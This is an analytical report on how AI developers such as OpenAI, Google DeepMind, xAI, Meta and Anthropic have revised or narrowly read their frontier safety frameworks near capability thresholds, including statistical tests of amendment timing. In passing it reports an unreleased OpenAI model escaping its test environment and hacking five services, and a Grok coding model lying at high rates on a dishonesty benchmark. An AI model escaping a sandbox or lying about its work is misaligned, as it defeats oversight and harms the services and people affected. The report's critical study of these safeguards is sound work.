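| xAI, next revision | 30 December 2025 | 43 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
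| xAI, latest revision | 30 June 2026 | 48 | 10 | 24 | 10 |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 7 April 2026 | 49 | 13 | 11 | 57 |

These counts show the direction of the changes better than their importance. Zhu counts the loss of a named committee as one change, the same as the loss of a promise not to release a model, and classifies a commitment as weakened if it became stricter in one respect and looser in another. Language models did much of the coding, and no other person coded the texts independently.

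### OpenAI's rewrite three months before a crossing

OpenAI published its first framework, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), on 18 December 2023. It graded models from low to critical in cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI planned to test each model with and without its protections. It would release a model only if the protected version scored medium or lower, and would develop it further only if that version scored high or lower.

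Version 2, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), replaced this on 15 April 2025. It keeps only two levels, High, which calls for safeguards before release, and Critical, which calls for them during development too. If OpenAI has not yet specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, it has to halt further development. The main changes went in both directions:

| Subject | Beta | Version 2 | Direction |
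|---|---|---|---|
| Release | The protected model must score medium or lower | OpenAI must judge the safeguards sufficient | Looser, for a good reason |
| Persuasion | Tracked, with thresholds | Outside the framework | Looser |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked, with thresholds | A research topic without thresholds | Looser |
| Self-replication | Enough to make a model Critical | A research topic without thresholds | Looser |
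| Critical in cybersecurity | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in all software | Does so in many well-defended critical systems | Stricter |
| High in biology | Help must be a meaningful improvement | Help must be a meaningful improvement on the tools of 2021 | Stricter |

OpenAI had a good reason to change the release rule. A model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests does badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, but a jailbreak can still bring that knowledge out. OpenAI called its old method of re-running the tests on the protected model "flawed" and promised to assess each safeguard separately. The change still made release decisions harder for outsiders to dispute, because a score is easier to challenge than a judgement that safeguards suffice. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of its own leaders, makes that judgement, and the chief executive or someone he names can overrule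 it. The chief executive or his nominee also decides on changes to the framework, which at Anthropic need the Board's approval.

Fixing the biology baseline at 2021 tightens the commitment. Without a fixed date, each new generation of chatbots would raise the level of help already available to anyone, so models could become steadily more dangerous without ever offering a meaningful improvement on it.

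The case for dropping persuasion is weaker. OpenAI argued that society as a whole has to deal with persuasive AI and that the risk did not meet its definition of severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. thezvi noted in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the beta framework had reserved its Critical level for a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. He accepted that much of the response has to come from society, but thought OpenAI should still track the ability. OpenAI published no scores with version 2 to show how close its models were to the old persuasion thresholds, so outsiders cannot tell whether it removed a rule that was about to apply.

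The timing of OpenAI's amendment fits the prediction that developers amend their commitments as they approach a capability threshold. OpenAI wrote in version 2 that it was "on the cusp of systems that can do new science" and that its models would soon be able to create a meaningful risk of severe harm. In June 2025 it said its models were nearing High in biology, and on 17 July, 93 days after the amendment, it first treated a model as High in that area.

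But the amendment probably did not spare OpenAI a delay. The beta allowed release if the model scored medium or lower with its safeguards in place, and a model that refused biological questions would probably have done so. Learning therefore explains the release rule well, but the removal of categories is still open to suspicion. Part of the new text was also stricter than anything OpenAI had promised before. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an early critique, called version 2 clearer and welcomed its attention to misaligned models inside the company. The critique still doubted that the document was "much of a commitment", because OpenAI had rarely said how sure it must be that a safeguard works.

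OpenAI's twelve-item change log also omits at least two changes that loosened its framework. Zhu found that the beta's promise to keep enabling outside research and government access had been reduced to a clause that leaves outside testing to OpenAI's discretion. Under a new footnote, versions distilled or fine-tuned from a model below High will ordinarily need no additional safety measures.

### What OpenAI may do if a rival is careless

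Section 4.3 of version 2 allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements in an area if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a High or Critical system there without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to prove that they are.

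If a rival releases a model that can help novices make a biological weapon and puts no filters on it, anyone who wants that help can get it there. OpenAI's filters then prevent less harm, and OpenAI could argue that removing some of them adds little harm. That argument gets easier to make as the rival gets more reckless. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival does not help much here, because even one weak filter would keep it.

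The duty to announce is more useful, because outsiders would learn when OpenAI used the clause and could ask for the evidence. A developer that quietly weakens its safeguards creates no such record. The clause also lets OpenAI respond to competitors without rewriting the framework, which a developer worried about a collective action problem ought to want. When OpenAI announced in August 2026 that its Astra model might be Critical, it tightened its controls and did not invoke the clause.

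Rivals can also influence OpenAI's decisions outside section 4.3. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning what competitors have already released and how well they appear to protect it. The three conditions do not apply to this judgment, so OpenAI could accept weaker safeguards because of a rival's conduct without announcing anything.

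### GPT-5.3-Codex and the disputed requirement

OpenAI did not amend the framework before another of its models crossed a capability threshold. By 10 December 2025 it was planning as though new models could be High, as Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI*. On 5 February 2026 the company treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, as its first High model in cybersecurity.

For a model rated High in cybersecurity, version 2 requires, among other things, that OpenAI have safeguards against misalignment, such as monitoring what the model does, before deploying it on a large scale inside the company. According to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, OpenAI acknowledged on page 29 of its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet this requirement. It called the wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant the requirement to apply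 only to models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It also said it had no robust way to test for this ability.

Some of the text in version 2 supports OpenAI. The column describing the risk says that a High cyber model "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy could get past the company's sandboxes and monitors. If the requirement exists to address that risk, it has no purpose for a model without that autonomy.

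But the requirements column contains no such condition. Thezvi and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, both concluded that the wording was not ambiguous. The early critique of version 2 had also assumed that High cyber capability triggers safeguards against misalignment.

An appendix to the framework also undermines OpenAI's argument. It lists five kinds of claim that OpenAI can make to show that a misaligned model could not do severe harm, the first of which is "Lack of Autonomous Capability". OpenAI was therefore free to argue that GPT-5.3-Codex could not act on its own for long, but it was supposed to support the claim with autonomy tests, which it said it could not do reliably. If the requirement applies to every High cyber model, OpenAI has to build the safeguards when it is unsure about a model's autonomy, but on its own reading that uncertainty excuses it from building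 them.

Five months later, an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked five services, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The disputed passage describes this danger of a model getting past a sandbox. OpenAI was not monitoring the model because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do. The breach shows that OpenAI's uncertainty about what its models could do on their own was a poor reason to do less. A stricter reading in February still might not have prevented it, since a test may not count as large-scale internal deployment and this was a different model.

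### The pauses of August 2026

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, was Critical in cybersecurity. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) says the company reached this conclusion the night before. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet new security controls, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

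OpenAI reported wider pauses on 18 August. It had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from feedback on its attempts, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20 per cent. OpenAI now requires this monitoring for reinforcement learning on all models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model.

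These are the clearest cases so far of a developer other than Anthropic giving something up near a threshold, and the question is whether the framework caused it. In version 2, OpenAI promised additional safeguards during development for any model it forecast would reach Critical. The promise came due on 7 August, and OpenAI acted on it the same day. Sam Altman, its chief executive, presented the slowdown as keeping a promise. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes him as saying OpenAI had always said it would act if "model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment".

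The promise to halt further development is harder to assess. OpenAI did not halt all work on Astra, since smaller-scale training and evaluations continued. It could say that it had not yet determined that Astra was Critical. It made that determination on 1 September in *Path to Astra*, which also described the safeguards it thought a Critical model needed. The halt applies only until OpenAI has specified such safeguards, so announcing the level and the safeguards in the same post meant that no halt was ever required. The text does not forbid this, and if the safeguards are good, it may be how the rule was meant to work. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether they are good, because version 2 gives examples of safeguards for High but none for Critical.

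OpenAI also had a reason to slow down that was unrelated to its framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) opens with two causes, the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra. The company insisted that its measures were not simply a reaction to the breach, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. But such an incident raises H in the earlier model, the harm a developer avoids by waiting. OpenAI could discount the possibility of a rogue model before July, but afterwards it was a known source of embarrassment and perhaps legal trouble, and a two-week delay was minor by comparison.

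In February, OpenAI crossed a threshold without an incident and read its framework narrowly. In August, it approached a higher threshold just after an incident and did more than the narrowest reading required. The pauses are good evidence that a leading developer can slow down alone, even though Anthropic had said four days earlier that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. They are weaker evidence that a written threshold would have been enough, because the rules were the same both times.

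### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

OpenAI said on 18 August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, which it believed no longer fitted the systems it was building. Constantin reports that most of the document dates to December 2023, but this is hard to reconcile with Zhu, who found that 32 of the beta's 41 commitments changed materially in April 2025. OpenAI had written in version 2 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical.

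OpenAI did not manage this. When it designated Astra Critical, its announcement still linked to the April 2025 text. OpenAI does not appear to have published a third version by 18 November, when its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described the company's current practice. OpenAI did update its Model Spec that autumn, which describes how its models should behave, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

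So far, the rule changes announced between the first warning of a crossing and the crossing itself appear to tighten the rules, though this looks like the time when a developer would weaken them. In November OpenAI said it trained frontier models without live internet access and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use and again before release. It also said it had held back a successor model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Holding back a finished model is a greater sacrifice than publishing a strict policy, so it should count for more as evidence.

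However, these rules are in blog posts, which OpenAI can replace without following the procedure for amending its framework. OpenAI wrote that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review its determinations, whereas in version 2 the group's review was a regular step before every covered release.

Staffing can also change without an amendment. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The beta framework made the Preparedness team responsible for testing, forecasting and regular reports, but version 2 refers only to "our team", so OpenAI could have disbanded the Preparedness team without amending the framework.

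### Google DeepMind loosened, then tightened

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024 and version 2.0 on 4 February 2025. The framework sets critical capability levels, which correspond to capability thresholds. Google also tests models against lower alert levels, which warn that a model is getting close to a critical level. In the summer of 2025 Google reported that one Gemini 2.5 model had reached the alert level for cyberattacks and another the alert level for biological and similar weapons. It published version 3.0 of the framework on 22 September.

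Google changed its threshold for automated research in two ways. Under version 2.0, a model reached the threshold if it "can or has been used" to speed up AI development substantially, "e.g. 2x", from the rates of 2020 to 2024. Under version 3.0, the model must have "been used" to speed up AI development substantially from "historical rates". Google's announcement described its definitions as "sharpened".

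Removing the figure makes it harder to show that the threshold has been reached, though not necessarily harder to reach it, since a rise of 50 per cent might count as substantial. If Google's research were moving at twice its earlier pace, an outsider could have quoted the old wording back to the company. Under the new wording, Google could reply that it does not regard this as substantial, or that it measures from a different period. Removing the word "can" loosens the threshold more clearly. A model able to double the pace of research used to reach the threshold before anyone put it to work, and now reaches it only afterwards. Anthropic's definition, by contrast, counts a doubling that Anthropic only expects.

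Google made other similar changes. It allowed itself to consider how much risk a model adds beyond what competitors have already released. It also replaced three named councils with an "appropriate governance function". It had promised to update a model's safety case, but now says it may do so if it thinks this necessary. Zhu calculates that a reader of Google's announcement could have identified three of the seven tightenings and none of the 17 loosenings.

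Version 3.0 came a few weeks after alerts that a capability threshold was near, which fits time inconsistency. The fit is imperfect because the alerts concerned cyberattacks and weapons, whereas the clearest loosening concerned research. The clause on competitors could matter in any area, and would matter most if Google declared that a model had crossed a threshold and then released it with weak safeguards.

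Version 3.1 is evidence against the view that commitments simply weaken as pressure mounts. Google published it on 17 April 2026, and by then its models were more capable and its rivals were closer to their own thresholds. Anthropic had dropped its pause commitment less than two months earlier, so Google could easily have followed. Instead, it strengthened ten commitments, added eleven and weakened six. Across the two revisions, Google both loosened and tightened its commitments, as the learning explanation predicts.

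Google's conduct between the two versions was less reassuring. On 12 February 2026 it released an update to Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini 3 reasons for longer. The update scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of reasoning puzzles, against 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework commits it to new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". Gallagher of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies' safety policies, asked Google whether it had published any. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done further tests confirming the model was safe to launch.

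A week after the release, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers that the new Deep Think had already been running on that model. She may be right, although Google did not confirm it. Whichever model produced the score, an increase from 31 to 85 per cent is a material increase in performance. If Google did run the additional tests, it kept the commitment to evaluate but gave the public no way to see that it had.

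### xAI's limit on dishonesty

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a draft framework on 10 February 2025 and has revised it four times without a changelog or an announcement. The full version of 20 August came six months after the deadline that xAI had accepted at Seoul, according to Gallagher. A missed deadline is what present bias predicts, although a new company short of policy staff might miss it for duller reasons.

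In the August version, xAI set one of the most precise limits of any developer. It would not deploy a model that lied more than 50 per cent of the time on MASK, a benchmark that measures how often a model lies when it has an incentive to.

A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 per cent. xAI argued that the limit did not apply because it had designed the model for coding. This argument has some merit, since a programmer who wants a function written rarely puts the model in the situations that MASK tests. But the limit was one of xAI's safeguards against losing control of its models, and Gallagher points out that this risk is arguably greater when a model acts as an agent, as coding models do. A coding agent that lies about its changes can do more damage than a chatbot that lies in conversation.

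Time inconsistency is a poor explanation here, because the promise conflicted with one of xAI's products within seven days. Since the release was so close, xAI had probably finished the model when it published the limit and could have run the benchmark. Either it had not checked, or it never meant the limit to cover coding models, which it could have stated in one clause. A later version of the text applied the limit to "system deployment" and made no exception in that sentence for coding.

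The limit did have some effect afterwards. xAI released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49 per cent, one point below the limit. The company may have worked to meet the limit, as intended, or it may have trained the model to do well on one benchmark without making it much more honest. xAI left the limit unchanged in its revision of 30 December, which strengthened three commitments, added five and weakened only one.

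By 30 June 2026, xAI had dropped the number. It now applies an unspecified acceptance criterion to each risk, with a margin of safety. This covers more risks than MASK did, and its vocabulary resembles that of the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, so xAI may have been writing for regulators. xAI gave no explanation, so readers cannot tell whether it dropped the measure because it was bad or because it was inconvenient. Dropping a bad measure would be reasonable, but xAI could have replaced it with a better one and did not.

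### Meta's larger and more permissive framework

Meta published its Frontier AI Framework on 3 February 2025. By 28 March it had replaced the file with a changed one under the same version number, without notifying readers who had downloaded the original. The original covered models that would match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced existing models. The replacement covered only models that would exceed them, so a Meta model that matched its rivals was no longer in scope.

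Meta published the full rewrite on 7 April 2026 under a new name, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. It added 57 commitments, strengthened 13 and weakened 11, the largest expansion among the four developers. The most important weakening changed the instruction for models at Meta's High level from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

The difference is smaller than the two phrases suggest. Meta had already told its staff to reduce the risk of such a model to moderate, which implies that they might then release it. Under the new text, Meta will not deploy the model externally without "strong additional evidence" that its protections withstand attack and bring the risk down to moderate or lower. The default has changed from withholding the model to releasing it on a condition, which is more demanding than before. This brings Meta into line with OpenAI and with Anthropic's ASL-3 rules,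 both of which allow a company to sell a dangerous model with adequate safeguards. Meta also listed this change in its changelog, unlike the edit of March 2025.

We do not know whether Meta was close to a crossing. The rewrite came without a dated crossing like those OpenAI and Anthropic have announced, so we cannot properly test its timing. If Meta expected to have a High model soon, changing the default spared it a delay, and the timing would be suspicious. If not, the edit made little difference to it. The 57 additions would be an odd choice for a company mainly trying to free itself from its commitments, although many are easy to keep.

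### Why a narrow reading can replace an amendment

OpenAI, Google and xAI each released a model that arguably fell under one of their own rules. None of them changed the rule's text first, and each explained why the rule did not require what it seemed to.

A developer under pressure can avoid many of the drawbacks of amending a commitment, whether before or after crossing a capability threshold, by reading it narrowly instead. The promise stays on the website, where recruits and legislators can read it, while the exception appears in a technical document that few people open. The developer can also wait for the test results before deciding how to read the rule, so it never needs to loosen one that turns out not to matter.

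The law also treats rewriting a framework differently from reinterpreting it. California requires a large developer to publish and justify a material modification to its framework within thirty days, but reading an old sentence in a new way does not count as a modification. The developer may still have breached its framework, but vague wording makes a breach hard to prove. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to Gallagher. No independent body settles such disputes before a model goes on sale.

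Counting amendments can be a misleading way to compare companies. In May 2025 Anthropic could have adopted the lenient reading of its security standard without telling anyone, but it amended the footnote and drew criticism for it. The count would include that weakening but nothing for OpenAI's handling of GPT-5.3-Codex, although Anthropic was more open.

Developers have to interpret their own rules to some extent, because nobody can write rules that foresee every model. Outsiders can ask whether a developer would have read a rule the same way before it knew the result. They can sometimes find evidence in how people understood the text when it was new, as with the early critique of OpenAI's version 2. They can also look at what the developer does when it is unsure. In February, OpenAI treated doubt about autonomy as a reason to do less, but in August it treated doubt about Astra's cyber abilities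 as a reason to do more.

The three cases come from one watchdog that looks for broken promises, so they cannot show how often developers read their rules narrowly. For example, OpenAI applied extra controls to Astra more than three weeks before it decided that the model was Critical, but a list of violations would not include this.

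## Testing whether amendments cluster near crossings

Several of the developers' amendments have suspicious dates. Anthropic excluded more insiders from its security standard eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI rewrote its framework three months before it first treated a model as High. But when a developer amends its framework often, some amendments will fall near crossings by chance. Anthropic alone published five versions in the 134 days from 24 February to 8 July 2026, so almost any date in that period is close to an amendment. The test is whether amendments fall near crossings more often than they would if the two were unrelated.

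### Fixing the rules before looking at the dates

To test whether amendments cluster near crossings, an analyst lists every version of a framework, dates the threshold crossings, codes the direction of each change, decides how long before a crossing counts as near, and compares the number of amendments in that window with the number expected by chance. A different choice at almost any of these steps can reverse the result, so the analyst should make these choices in advance.

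A developer's own version history is incomplete. Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks from their websites and the Internet Archive, and recorded a digital fingerprint of each file. Of the 43 files, nine are replacements that a developer posted under an existing version label. Most of the replacements corrected typos or links. Zhu judged two altered passages to be material, both in Meta's March 2025 replacement.

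Amendments to companion documents need their own counting rule. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company removed a safety goal on 19 October 2026, 22 days before it told investors that it had met its automated-research threshold. The removal should not count as a weakening, because Anthropic had achieved the goal, a better method of finding jailbreaks, nearly three months early. Anthropic also changed its legal compliance framework on 24 July to match the threshold it had redefined 16 days before, so counting both the redefinition and the framework change would count one decision twice.

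Some promises never enter a framework. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reported on 30 November that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days in the post that announced the wait. The promise tightened Anthropic's practice 20 days after a crossing, but a count of framework versions would not include it. The simplest consistent rule is to count changes to the framework's text and list other promises separately.

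A crossing could be dated to the day the developer first publicly says that it has reached a threshold or cannot rule this out. By this rule, Anthropic's crossings fall on 22 May 2025 and 10 November 2026. Its policy page, which logs amendments, still had no entry for the first crossing a year later, and Zinner found none for the second two days after it. The second date comes from a securities filing. Anthropic told investors on 2 November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November that it had met it. Playtech.ro's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* also reported this change.

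The developer controls the recorded date of a crossing, and may also recognise a crossing late. In the 2 November filing, Anthropic admitted that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. METR thought it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed, which would make the recorded date nearly four months late. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned against this view.

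The length of the window should come from the theory. In the invented example of a developer choosing when to amend, the best time was between one and six months before the crossing, so 90 and 180 days are reasonable. OpenAI's only rewrite shows a problem with each. It came 93 days before the company's first High model, so the shorter window misses it by three days. The longer window includes it, but OpenAI has had three crossings since July 2025, and the 180-day windows before them cover half the time since its first framework, so one amendment falling inside them is little evidence of clustering.

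### What Zhu measured

Zhu's September 2026 study carries out the first and third steps, the listing and the coding. Zhu defines a commitment as any statement in which a developer binds itself to a practice, whether the wording is as strong as "must" or as weak as "may". The study follows 710 commitments through twelve pairs of successive versions, including new commitments with no counterpart in the older text. Zhu counts a change as material if it alters what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how strong the obligation is, what the developer discloses or what consequence follows.

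Zhu then compared each material change with the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or an announcement. The question was whether someone who read only the account would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction. The share of changes that fail this test is the silent revision rate, which has a strict and a lenient form:

strict rate = (S + P) / M

lenient rate = S / M

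M is the number of material changes. S is the number that the account omits entirely, and P is the number for which it names the type of commitment but not how it changed. For example, Google said it had "sharpened" its threshold definitions but did not say that one of them no longer included a figure, so that change counts toward P.

| Revision | Material changes | Weakened, as a share of changes to existing commitments | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
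|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 82% | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 93% | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 94% | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 74% | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 38% | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 46% | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, first to February 2026 | 21 | 69% | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 73% | 71% | 25% |

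The other four pairs are xAI's, and xAI published no account of any of them. Across the eight revisions in the table, the developers' accounts did not identify 252 of 392 material changes (64 per cent) on the strict reading and 118 (30 per cent) on the lenient reading.

Across all twelve pairs, 230 of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, or 75 per cent, weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it elsewhere. The share stays between 67 and 78 per cent if any one developer is left out. This share excludes the 173 commitments that developers added, so it overstates how far the frameworks as a whole have weakened. If every addition counts as a strengthening, the share falls to about 48 per cent of all changes.

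Developers were also less open about weakenings. On the strict reading, their accounts failed to identify 70 per cent of weakenings and 52 per cent of strengthenings. On the lenient reading, the figures were 33 and 30 per cent. Developers therefore mentioned both kinds of change about equally often, but were vaguer about the direction when the change was a weakening. Zhu thinks this fits organisations that advertise their formal rules and say less about relaxing them, but does not infer intent, since changelog writers may simply be keen on the new tools.

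Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) had already warned in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that outsiders cannot easily tell legitimate adaptation from weakening unless developers publish change logs and explain their changes. They scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent, and some commitments had weakened without clear justification. They also argued that a stated limit on acceptable risk would make later loosening visible, but every developer scored below 25 per cent on setting one.

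Zhu's results suggest that a change log is necessary but usually not sufficient. In the one case Zhu checked, version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy, only the redline, a copy with every textual change marked, showed all five material changes. Anthropic's two written summaries missed two of the five on the strict reading. Zhu coded four of the five as weakenings, although Anthropic had not regarded them as significant. Zhu therefore wants the law to require developers to list each change and its direction.

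The study had no independent human coder. It used only Claude models for the coding and for checking it, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the developers studied. Anthropic's revisions were coded as among the most weakened, so there is no sign of favouritism, but human coders or another company's models would have been a better check. Zhu also wrote the coding rules and settled the disputes.

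Two more Claude models coded a sample of 50 changes and agreed closely with Zhu on direction (0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Agreement on whether the developer had announced the change was only about 0.6, below the 0.667 that researchers usually require even for tentative conclusions. When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the strict rate fell from 67 to 64 per cent, but the lenient rate fell from 53 to 30. The lenient rate therefore depends heavily on how a coder distinguishes a vague mention from none.

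### Anthropic's eight amendments

Zhu dated the policy versions but did not compare those dates with threshold crossings. Only Anthropic has amended its policy often enough for even a rough comparison: eight times in the 1,172 days from 19 September 2023 to 4 December 2026.

| Version | In force from | Days until the next crossing | Direction | Did it affect the threshold crossed next? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
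| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | 219 | Mostly weaker | In part |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | 52 | Mixed | No |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | 8 | Weaker | Yes |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | 259 | Mostly weaker | Yes |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | 222 | Mixed | Yes |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | 195 | Stricter | No |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | 168 | Mixed | No |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | 125 | Mostly weaker | Yes |

Zhu coded versions 2.0, 3.0 and 3.1, and the directions for the other versions are rougher judgements. Version 3.1 is listed as mixed because, although Zhu found four weakenings in it, it also made the research threshold easier to reach.

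Two of the eight amendments fall in the 90 days before a crossing, both of them before May 2025. The two windows together cover 180 of the 1,172 days, so an amendment with a random date has a probability of 180/1,172, or 0.1536, of landing in one. On average 1.2 of the eight would do so. The probability that at least two would is

1 − 0.8464⁸ − 8 × 0.1536 × 0.8464⁷ ≈ 0.35

A result like Anthropic's would therefore occur by chance about one time in three. Four amendments fall within the 180 days before a crossing, against 2.5 expected, and the probability of at least four is about 0.21. Neither result is evidence of clustering. If Anthropic published a ninth version soon after the November crossing, it would fall outside both windows and raise the 90-day probability to about 0.41.

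This calculation treats the amendments as independent, but corrections follow a rewrite, so amendments come in runs. One way to allow for this is to keep the gaps between amendments fixed and shift the whole series along the calendar one day at a time, moving any amendments that pass the end back to the start. A fairer probability is the share of the 1,172 positions in which the windows contain at least as many amendments as they do with the actual dates. The last column of the next table uses this method.

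| Windows | Amendments inside | Expected | Probability, independent dates | Probability, real gaps kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days before each crossing | 2 | 1.2 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| 180 days before each crossing | 4 | 2.5 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 90 days before each crossing and before 10 February 2026 | 2 | 1.8 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 90 days before each crossing and after 10 February 2026 | 5 | 1.8 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
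| 90 days before May 2025 and before 15 July 2026, METR's possible crossing | 5 | 1.2 | 0.003 | 0.02 |

The February date in the table is when Anthropic warned that its lower research threshold was getting hard to rule out. Treating that warning as another crossing and looking at the 90 days before it weakens the evidence for clustering, because Anthropic made no amendments in that period. Treating it as the start of an approach and looking at the 90 days after it adds three more amendments, and the result looks significant.

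The second treatment is closer to the theory, which predicts that commitments weaken during the approach. But anyone who adds the February date now knows that Anthropic rewrote its policy two weeks later, and choosing a window because something happened in it guarantees a low probability. METR's date has the same problem, and it also rests on a possibility that most of the researchers involved doubted. The February pattern is a good hypothesis to test on other developers' approaches, but the figure to report for Anthropic is the one from the rule fixed in advance.

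Even with that rule, the test of the theory is weak, because neither crossing required Anthropic to wait under the policy then in force. Crossing the old research thresholds would have burdened Anthropic most, but no such crossing was recorded because version 3.0 replaced those thresholds first. Tests based on declared crossings miss any threshold that a developer removes before reaching it, so they are biased towards finding no clustering.

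### Other reasons for amendments to cluster

A larger sample might show amendments clustering before crossings even if developers felt no temptation to weaken their commitments. Developers often declare crossings when they launch a model, which is also when they reread their framework, run its tests and write their safety reports. Researchers can test for this by comparing launches that involved a crossing with launches that did not. If amendments are equally common before both, the release calendar explains the clustering.

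Legal deadlines have a similar effect. xAI published a revision on 30 December 2025, two days before California's law on AI frameworks took effect. Microsoft used to promise to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and now promises to do so at least every twelve, a change it attributes to "regulatory obligations" in its changelog. The European Union's code of practice calls for an assessment at least every twelve months, so Microsoft seems to have loosened its promise to match the legal minimum. This weakens the commitment but has nothing to do with any threshold. The law can also determine when a company declares a crossing. Anthropic declared its second crossing in a prospectus, and might have chosen a different week without a share sale.

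A sincere developer may well make most of its corrections near a threshold too, because the tests it runs then are the ones that expose faults in the threshold's definition. Narrowing a threshold also postpones the day on which the developer has to say that it has crossed it, so an amendment that succeeded as an evasion could come many months before the recorded crossing, outside any reasonable window.

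### Telling the explanations apart

Since dates alone cannot settle the matter, an analyst has to look at what each amendment did and how the developer presented it.

| Evidence | If the developer is avoiding a burden | If it has learned something | If releases or laws set the timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Looser | Looser or stricter | Either, or towards the legal minimum |
| Relevance | Changes the rule about to apply | Changes the rule just tested | Changes any rule |
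| Lead time | Takes effect just before the rule would bind | Could wait until after the release | Tracks the deadline |
| Disclosure | Vague about what became looser | Names the new evidence | Cites the release or the law |

An amendment's direction is the easiest feature to observe, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. In nine of Zhu's twelve pairs, more of the changes to existing commitments were weakenings than strengthenings. If three in four revisions weaken a framework regardless of timing, two amendments that happen to precede a crossing will both be weakenings about 56% of the time (0.75 × 0.75). The stricter test is whether weakenings cluster before crossings more than strengthenings do.

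Whether an amendment changes the rule that is about to apply is more informative, because release schedules and legal deadlines give a developer no reason to single out that rule. Three of Anthropic's amendments, versions 2.2, 3.0 and 3.4, were both mostly weaker and relevant to the next crossing. One of them falls within 90 days of a crossing and two within 180. The probabilities of at least that many doing so by chance are about 0.39 and 0.23, so the sample is too small to show clustering even with this better filter. Relevance is also a poor way to distinguish temptation from learning, since the rule about to apply is often the one the developer has just tested.

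Lead time is probably the best evidence of whether a developer changed a rule to fix a fault or to escape the rule. A developer that has found a real fault can usually publish the correction, apply the old rule to its current model and start the new one with the next model. A developer that wants to escape the rule needs the change in force before it decides about the current model. By that standard, version 2.2 counts against Anthropic. The timing would have looked innocent if Anthropic had said that Claude Opus 4 would meet the old security standard and later models the new one.

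Zhu found that developers were generally vaguer about weakenings, so disclosure is informative only if a developer's accounts are worse for changes made shortly before a crossing than for its other changes. Zhu's corpus does not yet allow this comparison. Anthropic's two large revisions had strict rates of 56 and 67 per cent, but Anthropic also presented them differently, listing the changes in the first and explaining the second mostly in prose.

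### How much data a useful test needs

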